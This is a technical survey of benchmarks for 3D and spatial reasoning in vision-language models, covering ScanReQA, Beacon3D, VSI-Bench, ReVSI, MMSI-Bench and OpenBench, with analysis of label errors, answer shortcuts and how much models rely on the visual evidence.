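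The rotation test has an advantage over the filtered scores because three-quarters of its questions are new, rotated versions that were not selected using any model's answers. The original questions come from the filtered set, so LEO was already likely to get them wrong, but its accuracy is still low with the rotated versions included. The new wording may explain some of the low accuracy, though LEO was trained on many similar sentences.

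Models did worst on questions about distance, such as which object is nearest, scoring between 4.3% and 15.8%. On questions about whether an object is present, 3D-LLM scored highest at 44.2%, though random guessing would do better if most of these questions are yes-or-no. Ma and colleagues suggest that 3D-LLM keeps more local detail because it encodes points instead of whole objects.

### Asking for a relation in both directions

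Zhang and colleagues check consistency without moving the observer. Their test, ScanReQA, takes spatial relations from ScanQA and asks about each one in both directions. If the lamp is to the left of the bed, there are four questions:

- What is to the left of the bed?
- Where is the lamp relative to the bed?
- What is to the right of the lamp?
- Where is the bed relative to the lamp?

A model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model may have learned from its training data that lamps are often beside beds, but this knowledge is less useful here because both objects and both directions appear equally often among the answers. There are 1,104 such groups. Students checked the relations and removed those that don't work in reverse.

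| Input | Models | All four correct, average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions of the objects | 5 | 3.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 4.6% |
| Images, no training on these tasks | 7 | 5.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 9.2% |
| Images, with such training | 2 | 11.3% | GPT4Scene, 12.2% |
| Point clouds, with or without images | 5 | 6.3% | LEO, 11.2% |

The text models still receive spatial information, since the descriptions give each object's location and size. GPT-5.4 scored 4.0% with text and 7.3% with images, so even a strong general model without special training rarely got a whole group right.

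LEO answered 43.5% of the individual questions correctly. If its answers within a group were independent, it would get all four right in only 3.6% of groups, but it did so in 11.2%. So LEO is much more consistent here than in the rotation test. It may have learned some of the relations, or some groups may be easier, for example because the objects are common and the relation is "next to".

Zhang and colleagues found that the models did clearly worse on the reversed questions than on the original ones. This is what we would expect if the models had learned typical sentences from ScanQA, because the original direction would be more familiar. A model that had located the lamp and the bed in the room should find both directions about equally easy.

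Nevertheless, the absolute scores probably underestimate what models can do. ScanReQA doesn't specify where the observer stands, which determines what is "left" and "right". Several objects may also be to the left of the bed, and a model has four chances to name the wrong one or word the answer differently. A human score would show how much these problems matter. Beacon3D, another recent test, also requires several correct answers about the same object.

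In part of ScanReQA, the model has to choose an object's position from a set of coordinates. LEO scored 0.3%, but 99.2% of its responses were unrelated to the question. The score is weak evidence about whether LEO can locate objects, because it couldn't handle the format.

### Training models to use the scene

If models learn shortcuts because the training questions reward them, different training might help. Li, Zhou and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question with a copy that came with the wrong room. For the copy, the correct answer was a fifth option, E. The text alone no longer determines the answer, so the model has to check whether the room matches the question.

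After this training, a model without 3D input scored 0%. With 3D input it scored 59.0%, or 76.3% after an extra stage of training. The choice of test questions helps explain the zero. E was by far the most common answer in training, so the model without 3D input always chose it, but the test included only questions paired with the right room, where E is never correct. If half the questions had been paired with the wrong room, always choosing E would have scored 50%.

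The other scores do show that the encoder passes on some information about the room, though perhaps not much. A model only has to recognise the type of room to detect that a question about a fridge doesn't belong with a bathroom. It can then use the text alone to choose among the other options, as the blind model did in the ordinary version.

Ma and colleagues instead changed how much each training example counts. They compare how surprised two models are by each word of the reference answer, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the word. The weight for a word y is

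w = log p_blind(y | text) / log p_current(y | text),

where p_blind comes from the blind model and p_current from the model in training. Suppose the answer is "window". The blind model gives it a probability of 0.8 and the current model 0.5, so the weight is 0.22 / 0.69, or about 0.3. If the answer is "lamp" and the blind model gives it only 0.05, the weight is 3.00 / 0.69, or about 4.3. The lamp question then counts more than 13 times as much as the window question.

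The table shows the refined exact match after each kind of training. Real-ScanQA is a version of ScanQA that went through the same filter.

| Model and test | Normal | Blind | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEO, SQA3D | 52.2% | 50.6% | 48.2% |
| LEO, Real-3DQA | 19.1% | 13.6% | 29.3% |
| Chat-Scene, SQA3D | 57.2% | 51.4% | 48.9% |
| Chat-Scene, Real-3DQA | 22.1% | 14.4% | 33.9% |
| LEO, ScanQA | 32.3% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
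| LEO, Real-ScanQA | 6.1% | 5.9% | 13.9% |

Reweighting raised the scores on the filtered tests by roughly half or more, but both models then did worse on the full SQA3D than their blind copies. Ma and colleagues looked at 591 questions that Chat-Scene answered correctly before reweighting and incorrectly afterwards. The filter had removed 441 of them, and the blind model had answered 413 correctly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model lost shortcuts rather than 3D understanding.

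That explains where the earlier answers came from, but not why the new ones are wrong. A model that has learned to use the scene should still identify the window as the source of natural light. If it now gets such questions wrong, it has stopped guessing but has not learned to find the answer in the scene.

The filter removes questions with obvious answers, and reweighting teaches the model to trust obvious answers less. The gains on the filtered tests could therefore also come from the model guessing less common objects, without using the scene any better. Researchers could test this by training a blind model with the same reweighting and seeing whether it improves too. Ma and colleagues compare only the three kinds of training in the table.

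Ma and colleagues offer some direct evidence that the scene matters more after reweighting. On samples of 100 questions, the 3D tokens received more attention in both models, meaning that they had larger weights in the calculation of the answer. But attention doesn't always reflect useful information. Zhang and colleagues found that LEO consistently gives a lot of attention to the first few object tokens, whatever the objects are, and that masking these tokens raised its ScanQA score from 29.5% to 31.8%. The rotation test would be more informative, because a model that had learned to use the scene should get all four versions right more often. However, Ma and colleagues report its results only for the original models.

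## Having people retake the tests and asking about one object several ways

Someone has to look at the room and take the test to find unclear questions and wrong reference answers, because testing a blind model only identifies questions that can be answered without seeing the room. Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Mist over 3D Vision-Language Understanding*, had people do this for three of the datasets that use ScanNet rooms. They then built a new benchmark, Beacon3D, which asks about each object several times.

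### How often people match the reference

The team took random samples of 100 items. People either picked the object that a description referred to or answered the question, and they also rated the quality of the text from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Matched the reference | Rating of the text |
|---|---|---|
| ScanRefer | 69% | 3.70 (clarity) |
| ScanQA | 62% | 3.44 (questions), 3.60 (answers) |
| SQA3D | 80% | 4.64 (questions), 4.46 (answers) |

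With only 100 items, each percentage could be off by eight to ten points. The ScanRefer figure is still surprisingly low, given that the dataset's builders had already removed descriptions that led trained students to the wrong object.

The SQA3D figure is about ten points below the 90.1% that *SQA3D* reported for people, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The two groups may have differed in how carefully they looked or how strictly the testers marked their answers. Using the lower figure also reduces the estimated minimum human score on Real-3DQA, the filtered version of SQA3D, from about 76% to about 53%, which is still well above GPT4Scene's 33.1%.

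Huang and colleagues then rewrote the 100 ScanRefer descriptions to make them clear. People now found every object, and the 3D model PQ3D improved from 63% to 70% with no change to the model. Its misses fell from 37 to 30, so unclear text explains roughly a fifth of its errors. The unclear descriptions had also hidden most of the gap between PQ3D and people, which was only six points on the original descriptions but 30 points on the clear ones.

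### What the errors look like and what they do to a ranking

Huang and colleagues describe several kinds of error in ScanRefer, Nr3D and ScanQA. The examples here are invented to show how each one works.

- **Ambiguous reference.** "The brown chair at the table" doesn't identify anything if four brown chairs stand round the table.
- **Viewpoint-dependent words.** "The chair to the left of the table" depends on where the speaker stood, which the description doesn't mention.
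- **Wrong label.** The text describes a desk, but the dataset marks the chair beside it as the target.
- **Ambiguous question.** "What colour is the chair?" has two correct answers in a room with a black chair and a brown one.
- **Incomplete answer list.** The question is what stands next to the bed, and the only accepted answer is "nightstand", although there is a lamp there too.

They also found descriptions so long or ungrammatical that people had trouble following them.

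These errors matter most when models score close to people. Suppose a test has 69 clear descriptions and 31 that fit two objects equally well. Model A finds 60 of the clear targets and model B finds 57. Both have to guess on the other 31, and their numbers of correct guesses will typically differ by about four. Model B will therefore get the higher total score nearly one time in five, even though it found fewer of the clear targets.

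A larger test set reduces this kind of luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of annotators' habits. If annotators usually described whichever chair was nearest the middle of their screen, a model trained on their descriptions could learn to pick that chair. It could then score higher than people who had never seen the training data. Human accuracy therefore isn't a strict ceiling, and a model that exceeds it on a flawed test may only be better at predicting which object the annotators described.

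Rewording even a clear question can change a model's answer. Huang and colleagues rephrased SQA3D questions that had no flaws, and 16% of PQ3D's predictions changed from right to wrong. Its accuracy may have fallen by less than 16 points, since other answers may have changed from wrong to right. A benchmark that asks each question in only one form can't detect this instability.

### How Beacon3D works

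Beacon3D covers 837 objects in 30 rooms from the scan collections ScanNet, 3RScan and MultiScan. People wrote all the text, and two reviewers checked each item. A separate group examined a sample and judged about 95% of its labels correct.

Each object has three descriptions and three questions. Each description also has simpler versions, such as "gray chair next to the corner table" and then just "chair". The simpler versions fit more objects, and the model gets credit for choosing any of them. Huang and colleagues found that models failed more often on the detailed versions. Complex language may not be the reason, because in a room with six chairs, a model that picks a chair at random is always right about "chair".

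Most of the questions ask for something stated in the detailed description, such as the chair's colour, so a tester can check whether a model that answers a question about an object can also find that object.

For questions, GPT-4 gives each answer a grade M from 1 to 5, and the score per item is (M − 1)/4. The score per object is stricter, because an object counts only if all three answers get at least a 4. If a model's answers about a lamp get 5, 4 and 3, the average score per item is 75%, but the lamp doesn't count. Three grades of 4 would also average 75%, and the lamp would count. For locating, an object counts only if the model finds it from all three detailed descriptions.

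Beacon3D leaves out objects that are hard to tell apart in words, such as identical chairs round a table. This keeps the items clear but removes cases that a household robot would often face. Beacon3D also has no items that require planning or finding several objects.

### The results per item and per object

The table shows the results for the ScanNet rooms, in percent. Models receive the objects already separated, so locating means choosing the right one.

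| Model | Large language model | Locating, per item | Locating, per object | Answering, per item | Answering, per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViL3DRel | No | 61.8 | 39.8 | – | – |
| 3D-VisTA | No | 71.0 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 8.1 |
| PQ3D | No | 76.1 | 57.2 | 27.8 | 3.5 |
| SceneVerse | No | 73.5 | 52.1 | 40.3 | 6.6 |
| PQ3D-LLM | Yes | 70.2 | 47.4 | 27.9 | 2.3 |
| Chat-Scene | Yes | 62.7 | 44.3 | 45.8 | 7.8 |
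| LEO, both tasks together | Yes | 14.3 | 2.8 | 41.1 | 3.5 |
| LEO, locating first | Yes | 22.0 | 3.8 | 43.2 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o, given a list of objects | Yes | – | – | 57.1 | 20.2 |

Huang and colleagues interpret the large drop from per-item to per-object scores as evidence that models understand objects incompletely and are sensitive to wording. But some drop is unavoidable. If people got 95% of items right and made independent mistakes, they would get all three items right for 0.95³, or about 86%, of objects.

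The same calculation gives different results for the two tasks. PQ3D locates objects correctly in 76.1% of items, so if its answers were independent, its per-object score would be 0.761³, or 44%. Its actual per-object score is 57.2%, even though the per-item score includes the easier, simplified descriptions. PQ3D is therefore fairly consistent. If it finds an object from one description, it is more likely to find it from another.

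In question answering, SceneVerse scores 40.3% per question. If its answers were independent, it would get all three questions about an object right 6.5% of the time, and its actual rate is 6.6%. The comparison is rough because the score per question includes partial credit, but it suggests that SceneVerse's answers about one object are hardly more connected than its answers about different objects. However, the three questions can be about different properties, such as colour, shape and position, and knowing a chair's colour doesn't help with its position. The low scores per object are still a problem for a robot, which often needs several facts about the same object at once.

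The models generally did worse in the other two collections. SceneVerse was trained on rooms from both, but its score for locating objects fell from 52.1% to 37.5% in 3RScan and 35.9% in MultiScan. In MultiScan, no 3D model got all three questions right for more than 3.8% of objects.

### When the answer is right but the object is wrong

Before building Beacon3D, Huang and colleagues tested the link between locating an object and answering questions about it. They wrote questions from the rewritten ScanRefer descriptions and compared PQ3D's answers with the objects it chose. PQ3D answered 54% of the questions correctly. The table divides 100 questions by whether PQ3D chose the right object and whether it answered correctly.

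| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right object | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Wrong object | 14 | 22 | 36 |

The model picked the wrong object for 14 of the 54 correct answers, about a quarter, and the right object for 24 of the 46 wrong answers, just over half. Huang and colleagues attribute the 14 to shortcuts and the 24 to poor question-answering skills. They report that both shares were close to 50% on Beacon3D itself, across the models they analysed.

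Finding the right object seems to help. PQ3D answered 40 of 64 questions correctly (63%) when it chose the right object and 14 of 36 (39%) when it chose the wrong one. Still, 39% is high for a model that supposedly hasn't identified the object the question is about.

One explanation is a shortcut, such as guessing that a door is white because most doors are. Another is that PQ3D might choose the wrong one of two similar chairs and correctly say that it is brown, because both are. A third is that it might find the right chair when reading the question but not when reading the description, since the two tasks use different text and output stages. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the locating task is only a proxy for whatever locating a model does while answering. The proxy fails badly for LEO, which can hardly locate anything in their version, so almost all its correct answers would count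 as shortcuts.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a model can find the right chair and still guess its colour. If PQ3D could get 39% of the other 64 questions right without knowing the object, about 25 of its 40 double successes wouldn't depend on finding it. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, but it shows that there could be more than 14 shortcuts.

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. *CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that first call a separate tool for information about an object, such as its position or a picture of it, and then answer. The questions came from MSQA, a set of situated questions about scanned rooms. When the tool's response was replaced with a placeholder, 103 of one model's 317 wrong answers stayed the same. In one case, the model answered that a pillow was on the bed with or without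 the picture, although the pillow was on a sofa.

They also edited the tool's response so that the correct answer changed. The model's accuracy fell only from 49.7% to 43.4%. If it had not used the evidence, it would have kept its old answers and got nearly all of these questions wrong. Together, the two experiments suggest that the model usually uses the evidence but sometimes gives the typical answer instead.

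Hu and colleagues then trained models to rely on the evidence more. The reward depends on how much the tool's response raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = (1/L) Σ [log p(yₖ | evidence) − log p(yₖ | placeholder)],

where y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the correct answer. With one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the score per object on Beacon3D was 22.9% after training that rewarded only correct and well-formed answers. Adding the evidence reward raised it to 25.4%, while the score per item rose by just one point. The best of their models reached 65.6% per item and 26.5% per object. These gains are small in absolute terms, but they fit the idea that a model that looks at the object will be right about more than one of its properties.

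### Whether a language model makes locating worse

Huang and colleagues also conclude that large language models hinder grounding and don't fundamentally improve question answering. Their best evidence is PQ3D-LLM, a copy of PQ3D with Vicuna-7B in place of the small language model T5-Small. It scored 47.4% per object at locating objects, compared with 57.2% for PQ3D. It also did worse than PQ3D in the other two collections, by 5 points in 3RScan and 8 in MultiScan.

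This compares a large language model with a small one, so it doesn't show how the system would perform without a language model. In PQ3D-LLM, Vicuna only writes the answers, so it must have affected locating through the joint training, where it added many parameters to adjust. The team used the same training settings for both models, and settings that suit T5-Small may not suit a model with seven billion parameters. Training again with different settings would show how much of the ten-point drop is specific to this setup.

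The other comparisons are weaker. Chat-Scene, which uses a language model to locate objects, does worse than PQ3D and SceneVerse, although the three score similarly on ScanRefer. But their training data differ, and SceneVerse learned from a large collection of grounding data. *Error-Driven Scene Editing for 3D Grounding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extra training on edited scenes improved Chat-Scene's grounding in every category of Beacon3D, so part of its weakness comes from the data. In that paper, Chat-Scene without the extra training scored 41.0% per object, compared with 44.3% in Huang and colleagues' test, so differences of a few points may not mean much. LEO's very low scores come from a grounding method that the team added and consider unsuitable. ViL3DRel, which has no large language model, does slightly worse than Chat-Scene.

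GPT-4o is an exception in question answering. It got all three answers right for 20.2% of objects, while no 3D model exceeded 8.1%. It received a text list of the objects with their locations and attributes, so it didn't have to perceive anything. Huang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the main obstacle is perception and its connection to language. A strong language model seems to help a lot once it has the right information about the room.

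### Models that watch a video instead

Later tests support this explanation. In *Loc3R-VLM*, Qu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a video model to predict the room's layout and the observer's position. At test time the model needs only ordinary video, with no point cloud. In Beacon3D's ScanNet rooms it scored 62.4% per item and 23.4% per object, three times Chat-Scene's per-object score. Its advantage over other video-based models was largest on spatial questions, but it did worse than most of them on questions about shape and size.

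Li's *Probing VideoLLMs for 3D Awareness* compares a general video model, LLaVA-Video, with six models that add 3D information, either as input or during training. GPT-5 graded the answers, so the scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The difference may be small, since the two models that Qu and colleagues also list, LLaVA-3D and Video-3D-LLM, scored within two points of the figures in that list. The table gives the percentage of objects for which each model got all three answers right.

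| Model | ScanNet | MultiScan | 3RScan | All rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 29.9 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 22.9 |
| ROSS3D | 31.4 | 15.1 | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| GS-Reasoner | 33.0 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| VLM-3R | 24.4 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| Video-3D-LLM | 19.5 | 6.3 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-3D | 17.7 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| 3DRS | 19.5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 12.4 |

Only ROSS3D scored higher than LLaVA-Video overall, by about two objects. GS-Reasoner was the best model in ScanNet rooms, but its score in MultiScan was less than half of LLaVA-Video's, which is why it helps to test in more than one collection.

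Li concludes that the 3D models have overfitted to flawed benchmarks. That is plausible, since five of the six started from LLaVA-Video and most of them had further training on ScanNet datasets such as ScanQA. But this comparison varies both the 3D information and the extra training. To separate their effects, researchers would need to train LLaVA-Video on the same questions without 3D information and test it on Beacon3D. If its score fell just as far, the narrow training data would explain the drop.

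Different training data did help. Li turned Scan2Cap's object descriptions into 36,000 detailed captions for videos that had the 3D boxes drawn onto their frames. After training on these captions, LLaVA-Video scored 26.0% per object across all the rooms without any 3D input.

Li also played the frames in reverse, which shouldn't change the answers because the rooms stay the same. LLaVA-Video's accuracy changed by less than one point, but of the questions it got right in at least one order, it got 15.8% wrong in the other. For instance, after the caption training, the model correctly placed a wall cabinet above a cutting board when the video ran forwards, but placed it to the right of the board when the video ran backwards. Shuffling the frames during training only reduced the rate of these inconsistent answers to 14.3%. An earlier version of the model, trained on single images, had a lower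 rate of 13.0% but answered fewer questions correctly.

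## Testing general models on photographs and video

The strongest general models, such as those in the GPT and Gemini series, accept images and often video, but not point clouds. Most robots and vehicles carry ordinary cameras. Researchers have therefore moved much of their testing from scans to photographs and video. Simple questions about single pictures soon became too easy. *OmniSpatial* (2025) reports that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 90% on earlier tests of basic relations such as left and right. Newer tests require a model to combine several views or estimate real sizes.

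The main loss in moving to photographs and video is certainty about metric scale. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z makes an image of height h = fH/Z, where f is the focal length. A 2 m door seen from 4 m away and a 1 m playhouse door seen from 2 m away are equally tall in the picture. Moving the camera doesn't help, because if the whole room and the camera's path shrink by half, every frame stays the same. The viewer needs another clue, such as the usual height of a door or a second camera at a known distance from the first. With ordinary video, models must rely mostly on the usual sizes of things, so a test of distance is partly a test of general knowledge.

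### VSI-Bench

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which uses 288 egocentric videos of homes, offices, laboratories and factories from the ScanNet, ScanNet++ and ARKitScenes datasets. The team generated most of the 5,130 questions from templates and computed the answers from 3D annotations of the same rooms. People wrote the route-planning questions by hand. The model receives only the video. The benchmark has eight tasks, shown here with simplified examples.

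| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | How many cabinets are in this room? | Number |
| Absolute distance | How far is the keyboard from the TV, in metres? | Number |
| Object size | How tall is the stool, in centimetres? | Number |
| Room size | What is the floor area? | Number |
| Relative distance | Which of these objects is closest to the stove? | Choice |
| Relative direction | If I stand by the bed and face the window, where is the door? | Choice |
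| Route plan | Which turns take me from the door to the sofa? | Choice |
| Appearance order | In what order do these objects first appear? | Choice |

Choices get ordinary accuracy. Exact match makes little sense for distances, so numbers get a score called mean relative accuracy. If y is the true value and ŷ the model's answer, then

MRA = (1/10) Σ 1(|ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ),

where θ runs from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the term 1(…) is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ten limits on the error are thus 50%, 45% and so on down to 5%. Suppose the true distance is 2.0 m and the model answers 2.36 m. The error is 0.36 / 2.0, or 18%, which is within the seven limits from 50% to 20% but not within 15%, 10% or 5%. The answer earns 0.7.

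Because the score is relative, the same 36 cm error would score 0.9 at a distance of 6 m and 0 at 0.5 m, but a robot arm that was off by 36 cm would miss a cup at either distance.

People scored 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points more than the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Seven of the twelve open models scored lower than a program that always gives the most common answer for each task. People scored between 94% and 100% on counting, relative distance, relative direction, routes and order of appearance. Each task has 50 questions in the sample, so an overall score of 79% means that people averaged between about 44% and 54% on the three measurement tasks. The human score is therefore a poor upper limit, because a model that measured well could exceed 79% and still be much worse than people at telling left from right.

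Yang and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Pro explain 163 of its wrong answers and sorted the errors by hand. They attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning. In one case the camera panned right from the bed to the window wall, and the model wrongly concluded that someone arriving at the bed from the door should turn right instead of left. The explanations may not describe how the model reached its answers. The 71% figure also depends on the categories, because a wrong estimate of distance or size counts as faulty reasoning, although it could just as well be faulty perception.

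They then asked the model to place the objects on a 10 × 10 grid before answering. The distances on its grid were right for 64% of neighbouring objects but much less often for objects far apart. Drawing the grid raised accuracy on questions about relative distance from 46% to 56%, which is only five more correct answers if the test used the 50 questions from the sample, as the round percentages suggest. When given a correct, finer grid, the model scored 78%, so it still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong when it had the objects' positions.

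### Wrong labels and guessable answers

VSI-Bench takes its answers from scans, but people and models see the video. *ReVSI* (2026) shows that the two often disagree. Scans miss objects that are clearly visible in the video, and they give some doors and windows physically impossible heights. If a room has three chairs and the scan contains two, a model that correctly answers "3" is marked 50% off and scores zero. The answers also apply to the whole video, but many models receive only 16 to 64 frames, which may not show the object in question.

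Some answers are also easy to guess. VSI-Bench leaves out objects that occur only once, so 53% of its counting answers are "2". A program that always outputs "2" scores 62%, because it also gets 0.4 points for each question where the correct answer is 3.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much a model could learn from such patterns. They split the test questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each part. This is a stricter version of the blind-model method because the model learns the patterns of the test set itself. On VSI-Bench, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video. On MMMU, which has exam-style questions about pictures and doesn't use templates, the same training made almost no difference.

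An ordinary model never sees the test answers, but it can learn the same habits from training data made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without video, from 25.9 to 44.7. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have been achieved without video.

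The team also released a reduced version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, using hand-written filters for each kind of question. One filter, for example, drops questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their category. The filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54%. On the remaining questions, the trained model scored 48.7 with video and 32.0 without, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, which is good evidence that the filters chose the right questions to remove. But the gap widened a lot for only two models, both of which already had high blind scores. The filters also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones. This changed the mix of questions, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

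ReVSI went further and replaced the answers. It re-annotated the objects in 381 scenes by hand while checking the video, wrote new questions with more varied answers, and prepared separate answers for 16, 32, 64 or all frames. The table compares results on VSI-Bench and ReVSI. The VSI-Bench averages include the appearance order task, which ReVSI drops.

| Model | Counting, VSI-Bench | Counting, ReVSI | Average, VSI-Bench | Average, ReVSI |
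|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 74.0 | 46.9 | 61.8 | 53.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B (open) | 73.9 | 43.8 | 60.8 | 54.1 |
| Cambrian-S-7B (trained on spatial questions) | 73.2 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 49.1 |
| Most common answer every time | 62.1 | 52.2 | 34.0 | 31.4 |

Of the five models, Cambrian-S-7B has the highest average on VSI-Bench and the lowest on ReVSI. On the new counting questions, both open models and Cambrian-S do worse than a program that does not use the video. Gemini 3 Pro, which had looked like the worst counter of the five, scores highest.

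In another experiment, the team removed every frame that showed the object to be counted, so the correct answer was always zero. People got all the questions right, while GPT-5.2 got 74.0% and Gemini 3 Pro got 62.3%. The six models with special spatial training got between 0% and 8.1%. When the video was all black, InternVL3.5-38B usually answered "2".

This shows that the specially trained models often give a number without having seen the objects, but not that they ignore the objects when they are there. The question "How many chairs are in this room?" implies that there are some, and a model trained only on questions whose answer is at least 2 was never trained to answer "0".

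### MMSI-Bench

Six researchers in 3D vision wrote the 1,000 questions in *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) by hand instead of using templates. They looked through more than 120,000 images and spent over 300 hours on the work. The images show scanned rooms, streets filmed from cars, robot arms at work and everyday activities. Each question has four options and requires at least two images. Three separate reviewers removed questions that a person could answer from one image or from common sense.

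Questions in MMSI-Bench require combining information from more than one photograph. In a simple invented example, one photograph shows a fridge with a sink to its left, and another shows the same sink with a door to its left. Neither photograph shows both the fridge and the door, but someone who recognises the sink in both can work out that the door is to the left of the fridge. The benchmark's questions are harder than this and cover the positions of cameras, objects and whole areas such as kitchens, as well as sizes, shapes and movement. About a fifth need several steps of reasoning.

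People answered 97.2% of the questions correctly. The best of the 34 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 41.0%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 30.7%. More than half of the open models scored within three percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing. Size hardly helped. InternVL2.5 scored 29.0% with 2 billion parameters and 28.5% with 78 billion.

GPT-4o scored 22.7% without the images and 30.3% with them. This suggests that a model that hasn't trained on the questions can't work out the answers from the text alone, and because the questions don't follow templates, there should be fewer patterns to learn. The question writers had instructions to make the questions as hard as possible for models, so o3's 41% is not an estimate of how often it would be right about an ordinary kitchen. The human score shows that the questions are fair, and the gap between the human and model scores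 is still much larger than on VSI-Bench.

### Outdoor scenes with measured distances

MMSI-Bench includes outdoor pictures, but it has few questions about measurement and its questions are multiple choice. In *From Indoor to Open World*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that had improved at measuring rooms could also measure distances outdoors. People pushed a cart through campuses, parks, squares and historical sites, carrying a pair of cameras, a laser scanner and motion sensors that together recover true scale. The team turned about 20 hours of recordings into OpenBench, which has 8,736 questions on nine tasks. Software located and tracked the objects, and people helped check the questions. When a scene has several similar objects, such as street lamps, numbered tags in the video show which one a question is about.

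On a sample of 270 questions, people scored 60.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 36.8%. Both found distance hard, with people scoring 39.2% and Gemini 33.8%. The largest difference was in relative direction, where people scored 83.3% and Gemini 23.1%, about what guessing would give. Models were also much worse than people at estimating speed, where Qwen3-VL-32B, the best of the three models, scored 37.2% and people scored 65.8%.

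The difference between results on indoor tests and on OpenBench is clearest for the open InternVL models. InternVL3.5-38B scored 24.1 points higher on VSI-Bench than InternVL2-40B, its predecessor of similar size. On OpenBench the newer versions improved only slightly, and they got worse on absolute distance, even though those questions use the same template as VSI-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 17.8% to 13.2% on them. Wu and colleagues suspect that the developers' training data contained many questions like those in VSI-Bench, and they call the indoor progress "largely a mirage".

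That is probably too strong. On ReVSI, which has corrected labels, the same small InternVL3.5 model scored 54.6% on absolute distance, while always giving the most common answer would score 40.1%. The model has learned something about distances in rooms, even if only which distances are likely between which objects, but this doesn't help it in a park. Outdoor distances also vary more, and familiar objects give fewer clues to scale, so even a model that really measures distance could reasonably lose some accuracy outdoors.

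Two further experiments tested how the models arrive at their answers. In the first, the team removed the video. People's average score fell by 22.6 points, Gemini's by 12.4 and the GPT model's by only 2.2. This implies that people scored about 38% without the video, slightly more than Gemini scored with it. In the second, the team made artificial rooms in which some objects were abnormally large or small for their kind. Gemini's score for object size fell from 54.7% in normal rooms to 28.3%, while people's fell only a little. Gemini seems to have relied on the typical size of each kind of object, which would usually work in a real kitchen but fail with a child's chair or a scale model.

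The team then supplied the geometry that a model would otherwise have to extract from the video. If p₁ and p₂ are the positions of two objects relative to the camera at two different times, and R and T are the camera's rotation and movement in between, the distance between the objects is

d = ‖(R p₂ + T) − p₁‖.

Suppose a bench is 1 m to the right of the camera and 5 m ahead. The camera then moves 4 m forward without turning, and from there a lamp is 2 m to the left and 3 m ahead. From the first position, the lamp is 2 m to the left and 7 m ahead. The two objects are 3 m apart sideways and 2 m apart in depth, so the distance between them is √13 m, or about 3.6 m.

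| What the model receives, besides the video | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The formula only | 17.5 | 19.2 |
| The formula and both objects' positions | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| The formula and the camera's movement | 32.5 | 22.9 |
| The formula and all of these values | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| All of these values but no formula | 59.2 | 85.4 |

Both models can do the arithmetic almost perfectly, but they lack the input for it, especially both halves at once. This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning causes most errors on VSI-Bench, but much of the conflict disappears if we count wrong distances as perception errors. The last row shows that knowledge of geometry matters too, at least for Qwen3-VL, which often couldn't find the formula by itself.

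### Scores in late 2026

All the models in the OpenBench comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Newer results exist for the other tests and for some related ones.

| Published | Test | Model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | VSI-Bench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 46 | 79 |
| November 2026 | VSI-Bench | SpatialMind-10B | 72.3 | 79 |
| 2025 | MMSI-Bench | o3 | 41.0 | 97.2 |
| June 2026 | MMSI-Bench | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.2 | 97.2 |
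| September 2026 | Average for 3D and multi-view reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 94.1 |

The November figure for VSI-Bench comes from *SpatialMind* (2026), which describes a small model built for spatial questions. That figure is only seven points below the human score, but Cambrian-S-7B lost 18 points when ReVSI corrected the labels and questions, and SpatialMind-10B might lose a similar amount. The June figure for MMSI-Bench comes from *S-Agent* (2026), which also gives 41.9 for GPT-5.4, a small improvement for a year of development.

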